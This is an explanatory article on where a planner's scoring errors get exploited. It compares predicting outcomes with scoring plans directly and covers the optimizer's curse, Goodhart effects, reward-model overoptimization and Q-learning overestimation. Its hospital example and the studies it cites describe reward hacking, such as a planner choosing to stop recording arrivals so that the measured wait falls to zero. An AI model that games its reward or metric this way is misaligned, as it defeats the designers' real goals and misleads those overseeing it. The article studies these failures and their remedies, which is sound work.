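# Predicting outcomes versus scoring plans directly: where a planner's errors get exploited

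## What is the difference between predicting a plan's outcome and scoring the plan directly?

A planner is a system that chooses what to do by comparing possible plans, such as motor commands for a robot arm, moves in a board game, computer programs to run or policies for an institution. To compare them, it needs a number for each plan, which it can get in two broad ways. It can predict what the plan would bring about and score that outcome, or it can score the plan directly, without predicting the outcome.

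Either way, the planner's ratings of plans contain errors, and a search for the highest-rated plan tends to find one that the planner overrates. The errors may be in the predictions, in the standard for rating outcomes, or in a single score that combines the two. A 2022 forum debate about agents that optimize evaluations raised the question of where the errors are. Researchers in control and robotics call the same problem "model exploitation" when a predictive model is at fault, and "overestimation" when a learned estimate of future reward is too high.

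### The parts of a planner

A planner of this kind has a proposer that generates plans, an evaluation step that scores each plan, and a rule that picks a plan using those scores. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, studied two planners for simulated robots, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, whose user gives the goal as an image. The proposer draws a batch of action sequences at random. A learned model predicts the situation at the end of each sequence, and the score is the distance between that prediction and the goal image, so lower is better. The planner keeps the sequences with the lowest scores, draws a new batch that resembles them, and repeats, for 30 rounds of 300 sequences in the released settings. The final plan is the average of the best sequences from the last round, and the planner never scores that average. The planner then carries out the first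 part of this plan, takes a new image and starts over.

A planner's search and its evaluation of plans can fail separately. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a search failure, in which the planner never tries a good plan that it would have scored above the one it chose, from a scoring failure, in which it ranks a bad plan above a good one. Proposing more plans may fix a search failure. Exploited errors occur in the evaluation step and appear as scoring failures.

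### Two formulas

Write s for the present situation and p for a plan. A predict-then-score planner computes

score = V(M(s, p))

where M, the world model, returns the outcome it predicts for plan p in situation s, and V, the outcome score, returns a number for how good that outcome is. If M returns several possible outcomes with their probabilities, the score is the average of V over them. A direct scorer computes

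score = Q(s, p)

and goes from the situation and the plan to the number in one step.

Suppose a hospital's managers want to shorten the average patient wait, now 60 minutes. They use a planner that scores outcomes as minus the recorded wait in minutes, and one candidate plan is to hire more staff. A predict-then-score planner runs the plan through its world model, predicts a 40-minute wait, and scores the plan −40. A direct scorer, perhaps trained on what other hospitals tried and what resulted, takes descriptions of the hospital and the plan and may also return −40. It does this without separately forecasting waits or staffing.

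*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines both designs for a different choice, in which an AI agent has written several machine-learning programs and must decide which to run, when one run can take hours. A world-model selector first produces a trace, which is an account of what running the programs would yield, and then applies a decision rule to it. A direct selector takes the task and the programs and makes a choice "without generating any intermediate outcome". By this definition, a language model that reasons in writing about how two programs would train before naming a winner predicts first, while the same model trained to name the winner immediately is a direct scorer.

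The two designs can make the same choices. V(M(s, p)) is itself a function of s and p, so for any predict-then-score planner, some Q gives each plan the same score as the planner does. Lee and colleagues prove a matching result for their selectors, in both directions. The designs differ in how they compute the score and what they are trained to match. For studying errors, it also matters that only the predict-then-score planner produces a forecast, M(s, p), which someone can check against what happens.

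Keeping M and V separate also makes it easier to change what the planner values. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) counts this as an advantage of planning, since an agent can reuse one world model for different reward functions without adapting the model. If the hospital's managers decide that they care about deaths as well as waits, they can rewrite V and leave M alone, provided that M predicts deaths. A direct scorer would need new training, although it doesn't need a world model. According to *INF5390-13 Reinforcement Learning*, lecture slides from the University of Oslo, such an agent can select actions without knowing where they lead, but it cannot look ahead.

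Psychologists make the same distinction in human and animal behavior. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* describes choices that combine predicted outcomes with separately learned information about how desirable those outcomes currently are. Learning the value of actions directly is faster and takes less computation, but according to *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* it "discards information about the specific outcomes of actions".

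A predicted outcome need not be something a person can read. The world models that Zhang and Li tested predict an encoding of a camera image, which is a long list of numbers. Researchers can still check the prediction by encoding the real end state in the same way and comparing the two lists, but it is harder for a person to look at the prediction and judge whether it is plausible.

### Three meanings of "value"

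Much confusion comes from the word "value". In everyday speech, a person's values are their final standard of what is good. The hospital's managers and patients have such a standard, something like sick people getting treated soon. The planner contains only a stand-in for it, the outcome score V, which is defined here as minus the recorded wait and is rather crude.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards, a "value function" instead gives the expected return. The return is the total reward still to come, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ a little below 1. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition, in which the value of action a in state s is the expected return from starting in s, taking a, and then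 following a given policy, or way of choosing actions.

A learned guess at this quantity is a return estimate, and it contains an implicit forecast. The return depends on which states follow, what reward each one brings and how the system acts in them, although none of this appears in the output. Suppose a hospital's staff have worked double shifts for two months. The wait this month may look fine, but an accurate return estimate could still be low, because exhausted people make mistakes and resign. If the estimate is high, an engineer would report that the "value function" was wrong, but the error is in the forecast, not in anyone's standard of what is good.

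The word can also mean the direct plan score Q(s, p), and what that score estimates depends on how the scorer is trained. Lee and colleagues give an example with two programs. The first always scores 0.6. The second scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise, so it wins slightly more than half the time, but its expected score is only about 0.31. A scorer that learns which program tends to win will therefore rank the second higher, while a scorer that learns expected reward will rank the first higher.

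Reinforcement learning papers write Q(s, a) for a return estimate, but this notation doesn't reliably show whether the function is predicting an outcome or scoring a plan directly. The same learned function can do both. If a system uses it alone to choose the next action, it directly scores one-step plans. A system can also apply it at the end of a simulation, where it completes the world model's partial forecast by estimating the return after the simulation ends.

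### Simulating a few steps and estimating the rest

Many planners are such a mixture. They simulate N steps, add up the rewards they predict along the way, and finish with a return estimate for the state where the simulation stops:

score = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴺ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γᴺG(sₙ), with n = N

The r terms are the predicted rewards, sₙ is the last simulated state and G is the return estimate (most papers write it as Q or V). Chang and colleagues observe that planners in this family often simulate only three steps. A short simulation keeps the number of possible action sequences manageable and gives prediction errors less time to build up.

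Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, built a widely used planner of this type and tested it on 104 simulated control tasks, from locomotion to handling objects. One component turns the observation into an internal code, and another predicts the next code from the current code and an action. Two more predict the reward for a step and the return after it, and a fifth proposes actions so that the search doesn't start from purely random ones. At each decision, the planner samples action sequences, scores them by the formula above, shifts its sampling toward the better ones, and executes a single action before planning again. The model never reconstructs future observations. Hansen and colleagues train the code-predicting component jointly with those that predict rewards and returns, with the stated aim of predicting returns accurately, so this world model does not fully separate predicting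 an outcome from predicting a score.

*Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), on robot control, still scores candidate action sequences using a simulated trajectory and a terminal return estimate. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* proposes that people and animals plan in a similar way, working through the promising branches of a decision tree and using stored action values for the branches they leave unexplored.

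In a mixture, a forecasting mistake can go unnoticed in the return estimate. Suppose the hospital's planner is considering a year of double shifts, with minus the average wait as each month's reward and no discounting. It simulates two months and predicts a wait of 25 minutes in each, for a total of −50. Its return estimate for the other ten months is −250, so it scores the plan at −300. If the wait would really be 55 minutes every month, the true total is −660, and the planner has overrated the plan by 360. Only 60 of that comes from the two simulated months, where the forecast could be checked against the actual wait each month. The other 300 comes from the return estimate, which is a single total with no monthly forecasts to check.

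### Where the errors sit

With a full simulation and no return estimate, prediction and scoring are clearly separate in the hospital example. Suppose the hospital has a third plan besides hiring and double shifts, which is to stop recording arrivals. The world model correctly predicts that the recorded wait will fall to 0 and that patients will still wait 60 minutes. The outcome score counts only the recorded wait.

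| Plan | Predicted recorded wait | Recorded wait that would follow | Patients' actual wait | Planner's score | Score by the managers' real standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 60 | 60 | 60 | −60 | −60 |
| Hire staff | 40 | 40 | 40 | −40 | −40 |
| Double shifts | 25 | 55 | 55 | −25 | −55 |
| Cease to record arrivals | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | −60 |

A prediction error is a difference between the outcome that the world model predicts and the one that would occur. Double shifts have one, since the model predicts 25 minutes and the wait would be 55. A value error is a difference between the outcome score and how good the outcome really is by the designers' standard. Ceasing to record arrivals has a value error and no prediction error at all. If o is the outcome that would really occur and V* is the designers' standard, the total error in a plan's score splits into two parts:

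V(M(s, p)) − V*(o) = [V(M(s, p)) − V(o)] + [V(o) − V*(o)]

The bracket that contains M is the effect of prediction error on the score, which is +30 for double shifts. The bracket that contains V* is the value error, which is +60 for no longer recording arrivals. Some prediction errors don't affect the score. For example, V(M(s, p)) stays the same if the model wrongly predicts how full the hospital's car park will be.

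Both errors in the table are upward errors, meaning they make a plan look better than it is. A downward error can make the planner pass over a good plan, but it does not draw the search toward a bad one. A planner exploits an upward error when it selects a plan because of that error, whether or not anything in the system intends it. The hospital's planner selects the plan with the score of 0 because 0 is the largest of four numbers. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that one world model predicted a cube would attach itself to the robot's arm after a grasp that missed it. A planner trained inside that model learned to exploit such errors without any component having to represent the grasp as a trick.

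If the managers fix only one error, the planner can still exploit the other. If they rewrite the outcome score to count patients' actual waits, the plan to stop recording arrivals drops to −60 and double shifts score highest, at −25. Patients then wait 55 minutes. If the managers correct only the world model, the planner still chooses the plan to stop recording arrivals. It hires staff only after they make both repairs.

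A direct scorer may overrate the same two plans, giving −25 to double shifts and 0 to ceasing to record arrivals. The managers can't tell from those scores that the first mistake is about how nurses work when tired and the second is about what the hospital counts as a wait. They might work out part of this later if they know that the scorer's training target was minus the recorded wait, because they can then try a plan and compare its score with the new record. A gap between the two is an estimation error, and a gap between the record and the real wait is a value error. But if the scorer learned from administrators' ratings of proposals, the managers have no such target to compare with, because each rating already mixed a guess about consequences with a judgment of their worth.

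### Telling the errors apart in practice

A planner's choices alone do not reveal the kind of error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes this precise for policies. It defines two world models as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders under the same reward function. Reality and the hospital's world model disagree in this way about hiring and double shifts. Reward hacking usually means earning a high reward without the result the designers wanted. The matching definition for it holds the world fixed and compares two reward functions. Both definitions require only that a reversal exists, which is weaker than exploitation as defined above, since a planner may never select the policy in question.

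The paper then proves that any case of model exploitation can be restated as reward hacking, because some wrong reward function always produces the same kind of reversal between the same two policies in the true world. An observer who sees only that the hospital preferred double shifts to hiring cannot tell whether its planner misjudged fatigue or used an outcome score that favored double shifts for their own sake. Reward hacking cannot always be restated as model exploitation. When rewards depend only on the action and not on the state it leads to, two reward functions can rank the same policies differently, but no wrong forecast can change the ranking.

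Researchers usually separate the errors within the evaluation step by executing the candidate plans in a simulator and applying the same outcome score to the real outcomes instead of the predicted ones. Jia and colleagues describe the score on a predicted outcome as the score on the real outcome plus a prediction error. One of their planners chose a way of pulling a door because the world model predicted that the door would open, but in the simulator it stayed half open.

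Zhang and Li ran this test on the candidates from the last round of their planners' search. They measured how far the top-scored candidate fell short of the best one available, on a scale where 0 means always picking the best and 1 means doing no better than a random pick. For JEPA-WM in a maze task, the shortfall was 0.61 with predicted outcomes and 0.06 with real ones, so nearly all of it came from prediction errors. On Push-T, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, using real outcomes reduced the shortfall only from 0.58 to 0.53. A perfect world model would have helped little there because the distance to the goal image was itself a poor guide to success.

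*When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi et al., 2026) uses the same substitution to divide the planner's regret, which is the gap in real quality between the plan it picked and the best available plan. The part due to prediction is the gap between the planner's pick and the pick it would have made with real outcomes and the same score. The part due to the score is the gap between that second pick and the best plan. In the hospital, the original planner would have chosen to stop recording arrivals even with perfect forecasts, so its whole regret of 20 minutes comes from the outcome score. After the managers repair the score, the planner picks double shifts, and its whole regret of 15 minutes comes from prediction.

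Lu and colleagues then sorted wrong picks by whether using the real outcomes would have led to a nearly optimal choice. Across their models and tasks, failures of prediction occurred in 28 to 94 percent of starting states, and failures of the objective in 0 to 20 percent. Prediction failures were more common in every pairing of model and task, including Push-T, which is in tension with Zhang and Li's result on that task. The two teams used different trained models and candidates, and Lu and colleagues counted wrong picks beyond a tolerance while Zhang and Li measured the size of the loss, so neither result is likely to be a fixed property of the task.

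The substitution is possible with V(M(s, p)) because researchers can replace M's prediction with the real outcome before V scores it. Q(s, p) has no intermediate prediction to replace, so researchers who want to classify a direct scorer's mistakes have to know what it was estimating or build a separate forecast to compare it with.

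## Why does picking the highest score pick out errors, and which errors?

The plan with the highest score tends to be one that the planner overrates, even if the planner's scores are right on average. The planner scores some plans too high and others too low, and the ones it scores too high are more likely to come first. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a decision maker who picks the option with the largest estimate should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased.

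### Why unbiased scores still overrate the winner

Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an error that averages zero. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, so the winner's score is at least as high as the score of the best plan, the one with the highest true value. The best plan's score equals its true value on average, so the winner's score averages at least that much. The winner's true value can't be higher than the best plan's, so on average it is no higher than the winner's score, and it is lower whenever errors can change which plan wins.

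The effect is largest when the options' true values are close. In a 2007 correction to their simulation results, Smith and Winkler put the expected disappointment at 0.85 for three equally good options whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. It falls to 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and to 0.07 when they are 3 apart, where the best option is chosen 98 percent of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of 1, so the disappointment shrinks more slowly as the gap grows than they first reported.

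The expected error in the winning plan's score grows with the number of candidates. If N plans are equally good and their scores have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ, the winner's expected error is σ times the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For large N, this is about σ√(2 ln N).

| Candidates (N) | Winner's expected error, in units of σ | √(2 log N) |
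|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 5.26 |

The middle column uses exact values from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* for up to 100 candidates, and a formula from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* for more than 100. The square-root expression is an upper bound and is much too high for small N. The error grows slowly, increasing only by half, from 3.24 to 4.87, when there are a thousand times as many candidates.

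As Jia and colleagues point out, an error shared by all candidate plans doesn't change which one is picked, so only errors that differ between plans matter here. If the hospital's world model underestimates every wait by ten minutes, the managers will still pick the right plan, but waits will be ten minutes longer than predicted.

### How much of the winning score is real?

To find out which errors the search selects, divide each plan's score into three parts:

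score = true value + prediction error + value error

Both errors here refer to effects on the score, and forecasts that are about equally wrong can affect it very differently. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) compared two world models of a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key and open a door. The models' total prediction errors differed by only 1 percent. The planner reached the goal in 97 percent of episodes with the model whose added errors concerned irrelevant features, but in only 37 percent with the model whose errors mostly concerned things like the key's position.

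Now assume that the three parts are independent Gaussians that average zero across plans. Take any one part and let k be its variance divided by the variance of the whole score. If you subtract k times the score from the part, what remains has zero covariance with the score. For jointly Gaussian quantities, zero covariance means independence, so the remainder averages zero whatever the score is. The part itself therefore averages k times the score. The planner chooses by score alone, so the fact that a plan came first carries no further information about its parts. It follows that

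expected part of the winning score = expected winning score × (variance of the part ÷ variance of the score)

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the same rule for a score that consists of the true reward and a single noise term.

Suppose the standard deviations are 1 for true value, 1 for prediction error and 0.5 for value error. The variances add up to 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25, so the score has a standard deviation of 1.5. The best of 1,000 plans then scores about 3.24 × 1.5 = 4.86. Of this, 2.16 is true value, 2.16 is prediction error and 0.54 is value error. A planner without errors would find a plan worth about 3.24.

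The value error has half the standard deviation of the prediction error but contributes only a quarter as much to the winning plan's score, because each error's contribution is proportional to its variance. Perfect predictions would therefore raise the winner's true value from 2.16 to 2.90, while a perfect outcome score would raise it only to 2.29. But perfect predictions would also increase the winner's value error from 0.54 to 0.72, because that error would then make up a larger share of the variation in scores.

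Adding candidates does not change the shares of the winner's score that come from true value and from error. With a million plans instead of 1,000, the winner's true value rises to about 3.24 and the overrating grows from 2.70 to 4.06. A planner without errors gets that true value from only 1,000 plans. Lee and colleagues make a similar calculation for choosing among computer programs. In their Gaussian model, a judge that picks the better of two programs 61.5 percent of the time needs 907 candidates to do as well as one that picks it 79.4 percent of the time and sees eight.

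A direct scorer has a single error. If that error has standard deviation e, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans has an average true value of 3.24/√(1 + e²). This equals the predict-then-score planner's 2.16 when e² = 1 + 0.25, or e ≈ 1.12. The direct scorer would get 2.29 with e = 1 and 1.80 with e = 1.5. The two planners match at an e well below 1 + 0.5, the sum of the predict-then-score planner's two errors, because independent errors partly cancel.

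In the worst case, errors don't cancel this way. Lee and colleagues bound the score error of a planner whose world model imitates a process with H stages, where rewards run from 0 to 1. If the model is off by at most ε at each stage and the evaluator by at most δ, the score is off by at most Hε + δ. The planner's regret is at most twice that sum, and a direct scorer's regret is at most twice its own largest error. These are upper limits, so they don't determine which design chooses better.

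Smith and Winkler's remedy for the curse is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods. In the Gaussian example, this means dividing every score by 2.25, which lowers the winner's score from 4.86 to the correct expectation of 2.16. The planner still picks the same plan, since every score shrinks by the same factor. The choice improves only if the planner knows that some scores are less reliable than others. For example, a score of 4 whose error has a standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.8, while a score of 3 whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks only to 2.4, so the planner picks the second plan.

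There is evidence that the simple Gaussian model describes some real optimization well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied reward models, which are networks that learn to score a language model's responses from comparisons between pairs of them. They treated a large reward model as the true standard, trained smaller ones on its preferences, and optimized responses against the smaller ones. In their theory, the gain in true reward is at most σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K measures how far the optimization moves the language model from its original behavior, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A law of this form fitted their results with an R² of 97 to 99 percent. Under this law, for a given number of comparisons,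 harder optimization eventually stops adding true reward. They conclude that the process resembles choosing among independent Gaussian values with noisy information.

### Heavy tails let one error take over

If a plan's true value and its prediction error are both Gaussian, a high score usually comes from both being high, because extreme Gaussian values are so rare. If two independent standard Gaussian quantities add up to 10, a split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as 10 and 0. Suppose instead that the chance of a prediction error above x falls as 1/x³. Then one plan in 1,000 has an error above 10, and one in a million has an error above 100. No Gaussian true value comes close to that, so the plan with the huge error gets the highest score, and its true value is probably about average.

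Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. Their theorem assumes that the error meets a slightly stronger form of this condition, that true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, and that the two are independent. Under these assumptions, as the required score rises, the expected true value of the plans that reach it returns to the average over all plans, so the real gain from selection vanishes. If the errors instead have sufficiently light tails and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound.

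The theorem extends to three parts if the two light-tailed ones are grouped together. If forecast errors have the heavy tail, rare but very large ones can dominate the winning score even when value errors have the larger variance. The reverse holds if value errors have the heavy tail. If true value has the heaviest tail, the search mostly finds plans that really are good.

Moderate selection raises the true value, so if that gain vanishes under stronger selection, selecting harder must do harm at some point. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds this harm when the errors have a power-law tail thicker than that of the true goal. Among the top scores, a higher score then goes with a lower true value. The paper's rough estimate is that even if score and goal have an overall correlation of 0.99, choosing more narrowly than the top 14 percent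 can be counterproductive. To choose safely from the top 1 percent, the correlation would need to be 0.99995.

When developers train a language model on a learned reward, they usually add a penalty for moving far from the model's original behavior. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty doesn't solve the problem if the errors are heavy-tailed. A model can get an arbitrarily high average reward while behaving almost exactly as before, because an occasional, enormously overrated response is enough to raise the average. This can happen even if its responses are no better than they were before training.

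Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The rewards for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normal, although a test on random strings of tokens was ambiguous. A gradient-guided search also found no rewards large enough to cause the problem. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed. If such errors are also independent of true value, then in theory true value should rise steadily with optimization. Yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that true reward eventually falls as optimization continues. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on how good the response is.

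### Errors that depend on a plan's true value

When the parts of a score are Gaussian but not independent, each part's share of the winning score is its covariance with the score divided by the score's variance. If true value has variance a, the total error has variance b and the two have covariance c, the share of true value is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives this formula. In the example above, a = 1 and b = 1.25. If the planner overrates bad plans so consistently that c = −1, the share of true value is 0 and the whole winning score is error.

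The size of the errors can also depend on true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which true value follows a standard Gaussian and the error averages zero for every plan. Plans with true values between −1 and 1 have Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other plans have no error. A plan outside this range can score 10 only if its true value is 10, which is 10 standard deviations above average. A plan worth about 1 needs an error of 9, which is only 4.5 standard deviations. Nearly all plans with very high scores are therefore mediocre, and true value stops rising with score even though the distributions of true value and error all have light tails.

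Selecting for higher scores can make the chosen plan worse, not just stop improving it. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example with heavy-tailed errors that tend to be larger for plans of lower value, in which the expected true value falls to its minimum as the score rises. In an example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the expected true value falls without limit because the error's tail is heaviest for the worst plans, even though the error has the same mean and variance at every level of true value. An engineer who checked only the mean and variance would not notice the danger.

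### One error, two ways to divide it

So far the prediction error and the value error have been separate quantities, but for some plans the dividing line depends on where one measures the value error. The earlier formula, in which V* is the designers' standard, divides the total error at the real outcome o:

[V(M(s, p)) − V(o)] + [V(o) − V*(o)]

The managers can also divide the same total at the predicted outcome, M(s, p):

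[V*(M(s, p)) − V*(o)] + [V(M(s, p)) − V*(M(s, p))]

In both lines, the left bracket is the effect of the prediction error and the right bracket is the value error. The two divisions give the same result for the hospital's plan to use double shifts and for its plan to stop recording arrivals, because each plan has only one kind of error. They give different results for a plan that does both. Suppose the world model predicts a recorded wait of 0 and an actual wait of 25 minutes for this combined plan, when patients would really wait 55 minutes. The planner scores the plan at 0, but its real value is −55.

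| Plan | Total error | Divided at the real outcome | Divided at the predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double shifts | 30 | 30 prediction, 0 value | 30 prediction, 0 value |
| Cease to record arrivals | 60 | 0 prediction, 60 value | 0 prediction, 60 value |
| Both together | 55 | 0 prediction, 55 value | 30 prediction, 25 value |
| Triple shifts | 90 | 90 prediction, 0 value | 70 prediction, 20 value |

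For the combined plan, the forecast of how long patients actually wait is off by 30 minutes. The outcome score depends only on the recorded wait, so this mistake doesn't affect it, and dividing the total error at the real outcome assigns all 55 points to the value error. The managers' own standard does take the mistake into account, so dividing the total at the predicted outcome assigns 30 points to prediction.

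For triple shifts, the world model has extended a trend too far and predicts a wait of −20 minutes, when the real wait would be 70. The outcome score turns −20 into +20. The score is correct for every wait that could occur under this plan, so there is no value error if we divide the error at the real outcome. Dividing it at the predicted outcome requires judging an impossible wait. If the managers rate a negative wait no higher than a wait of 0, the outcome score for −20 is at least 20 points too high.

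Dividing at the real outcome gives the change in the score if the managers perfect only the world model. This repair doesn't change the combined plan's score. Dividing at the predicted outcome gives the change if they perfect only the outcome score. This repair lowers the combined plan's score to −25, which is still 30 points too high.

When researchers replace predicted outcomes with real ones from a simulator, they split the total error into value error, measured on real outcomes, and prediction error. A small value error in such a test doesn't show that the outcome score handles strange predictions well. On one set of robot tasks, for example, the score that Jia and colleagues studied separated successes from failures well on real outcomes but was near chance on predicted ones, and this method counts the whole drop as prediction error. Lee and colleagues avoid choosing where to make this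 split because their bound uses the evaluator's largest error over all outcomes, including those that can't occur.

The division also affects the standard deviations in the Gaussian example, and therefore the shares of the two errors, but it doesn't change the total error or the break-even point for a direct scorer.

### Searches that learn from earlier scores

The calculations above assume that someone fixes the list of candidates before seeing any scores. Many planners instead use the scores to generate new candidates, and the overrating can then grow much faster than √(2 log N).

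In a simple example, each plan consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, and all plans are equally good in reality. Each choice adds a small error to the score, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and switching the answer flips the error's sign. The total error of a random plan has a standard deviation of 1, so the best of 1,000 random plans is overrated by about 3.2. A search can instead start from one plan, change one choice at a time and keep each change that raises the score. After 101 scores, every choice is set so that its error raises the score, and the plan is overrated by about 8. Random sampling would need more than a quadrillion plans to find one that overrated. If the score is a smooth function of the plan, as it is with most neural networks, a gradient shows at once how to change every part of the plan to raise the score.

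Machine-learning competitions have the same weakness. *The Ladder* (2015) analyzes a competitor who submits k random guesses at n hidden yes-or-no labels, keeps the guesses that score better than chance and combines them by majority vote. The combined guess appears to beat chance by order √(k/n), although the competitor knows nothing about the labels. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) compares this with submissions chosen in advance, whose scores are off by at most order √(log(k)/n). With 1,000 submissions and 10,000 labels, these are roughly 0.32 and 0.03, ignoring constant factors.

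Even for such searches, the average overrating is limited. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove that it is at most σ√(2I), where I is the mutual information between the choice and the noisy estimates, which measures how strongly the choice depends on the noise. The bound holds for any selection rule, provided the errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. If the choice is independent of the noise, I is zero and the chosen plan is not overrated on average. I is at most log N, where N counts every plan the search could have chosen, not just those it tried. In the example N is 2¹⁰⁰, so the limit is 11.8.

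Learning from scores does not by itself change which errors the search selects. If true value also came from 100 small independent Gaussian contributions, the winning score would still contain true value and error in proportion to their variances. The proportions change when the search moves to plans with larger errors. Jia and colleagues note that their world models' errors grow with distance from the training data. If the standard deviation of the prediction error doubles from 1 to 2 in the region the search reaches, prediction error's share of the winning score rises from 44 to 76 percent, and true value's share falls from 44 to 19 percent.

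## How do planners that score plans directly go wrong?

Like any noisy evaluation, a direct scorer overrates the plans it ranks first. Some direct scorers then learn from those overrated plans. The simplest example is Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that stores a return estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. The system normally takes the action with the highest estimate.

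### How training spreads an inflated maximum

Suppose the system takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning then moves Q(s, a) toward a training target:

target = r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

If the next state s′ offers ten actions that are all worth 0, and their estimates have independent Gaussian errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 1.54. *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) identified this overestimation as a main reason why Q-learning often failed when combined with neural networks. It showed that for n equally good actions with independent errors uniform between −ε and ε, the Q-learning target is too high by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, where γ is the discount factor.

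The inflated target becomes the estimate for an earlier action, and the next update takes a maximum over such estimates. Suppose there are no rewards anywhere, every state has ten actions, γ is 0.9, and each estimate has a new error with a standard deviation of 1. Actions that lead to s′ get an average target of 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39. One step earlier, the highest estimate averages 1.39 + 1.54 = 2.93, so the average target is 2.63. The step before that has an average target of 3.75. Over many steps back, the average target approaches 14, although every true value is 0.

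This inflation is larger where many actions look about equally good, so it can change which action scores highest. Suppose a robot can enter a corridor with a single action worth 1 or a room with ten actions each worth 0. With the same errors, the corridor's highest estimate averages 1 and the room's averages 1.54, so the robot learns to prefer the room.

Discounting makes such reversals more likely on long paths. If reaching a goal is worth 1, the correct values of the steps toward it, counting backward from the goal, are 1, γ, γ² and so on, so neighboring steps differ only slightly when γ is close to 1. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that, in their worst case, Q-learning should be expected to fail on a path of 60 steps with five actions each if ε exceeds 0.0094, whatever the discount factor. In their tests with a simulated robot that had to steer around an obstacle, even the best method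 failed completely when γ was 0.98. One of the less successful networks often overestimated values by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

The problem persisted in much larger systems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) studied DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a deep neural network to play Atari video games from the screen image. In the six games shown, DQN's estimates were consistently higher than the discounted rewards the trained system actually collected, and in some games the scores fell when the overestimation began. The games are deterministic, so randomness in the environment wasn't the cause. In a separate example, the paper fitted curves to exact values at a few sampled states, and the maximum over ten such curves was still too high almost everywhere between the samples.

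### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to choose an action with one set of estimates and value it with another. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt trains two sets, A and B, on separate experiences. Each update to A uses A to choose the best next action and B to value it. If A overrates an action by luck, the same luck doesn't inflate B's value for it, because B's errors are independent. Double DQN, the version for Atari, uses an older copy of the same network for B, so it doesn't need to train another one. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that its estimates were much closer to the rewards it collected and that it learned more stably.

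Picking an action with A and valuing it with B can underestimate the best action's value, because A sometimes picks a worse action and B then gives an unbiased value for that action. Van Hasselt proves that this happens whenever the actions differ in true value but their estimates overlap.

Clipped double Q-learning trains two value estimates and uses the lower one in the target. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) introduced it after other remedies worked poorly in systems where a separate network proposes the actions. Using the lower value can't add overestimation beyond that of ordinary Q-learning. It also favors states whose values are more certain, because the lower of two estimates tends to fall further when their errors are larger.

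The table shows each method's average estimate of the best action's value, assuming all errors are independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1. The method in the last row picks an action using one set of estimates, then uses the lower of the two estimates of that action's value in the target.

| Method | Ten actions worth 0 | Two actions worth 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the best action | 0 | 1 |
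| Maximum of one set | 1.54 | 1.20 |
| One set picks, the other values | 0 | 0.76 |
| Lower of the two values | −0.05 | 0.42 |

Both remedies nearly remove the bias when the actions are equally good, but they overcorrect when one action is better. In practice the two estimates usually share training data, so their errors are partly alike and some overestimation can remain. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) describes another method, which averages several estimates to reduce the variance of their errors, since the inflation depends on that variance. Averaging four independent estimates would lower the 1.54 in the table to 0.77, which is still too high.

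*Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) points out that underestimates also spread backward through the training target. They can keep the planner away from good actions, rather than attract it to bad ones. If it never tries an underrated action, it never collects the experience that would correct the estimate.

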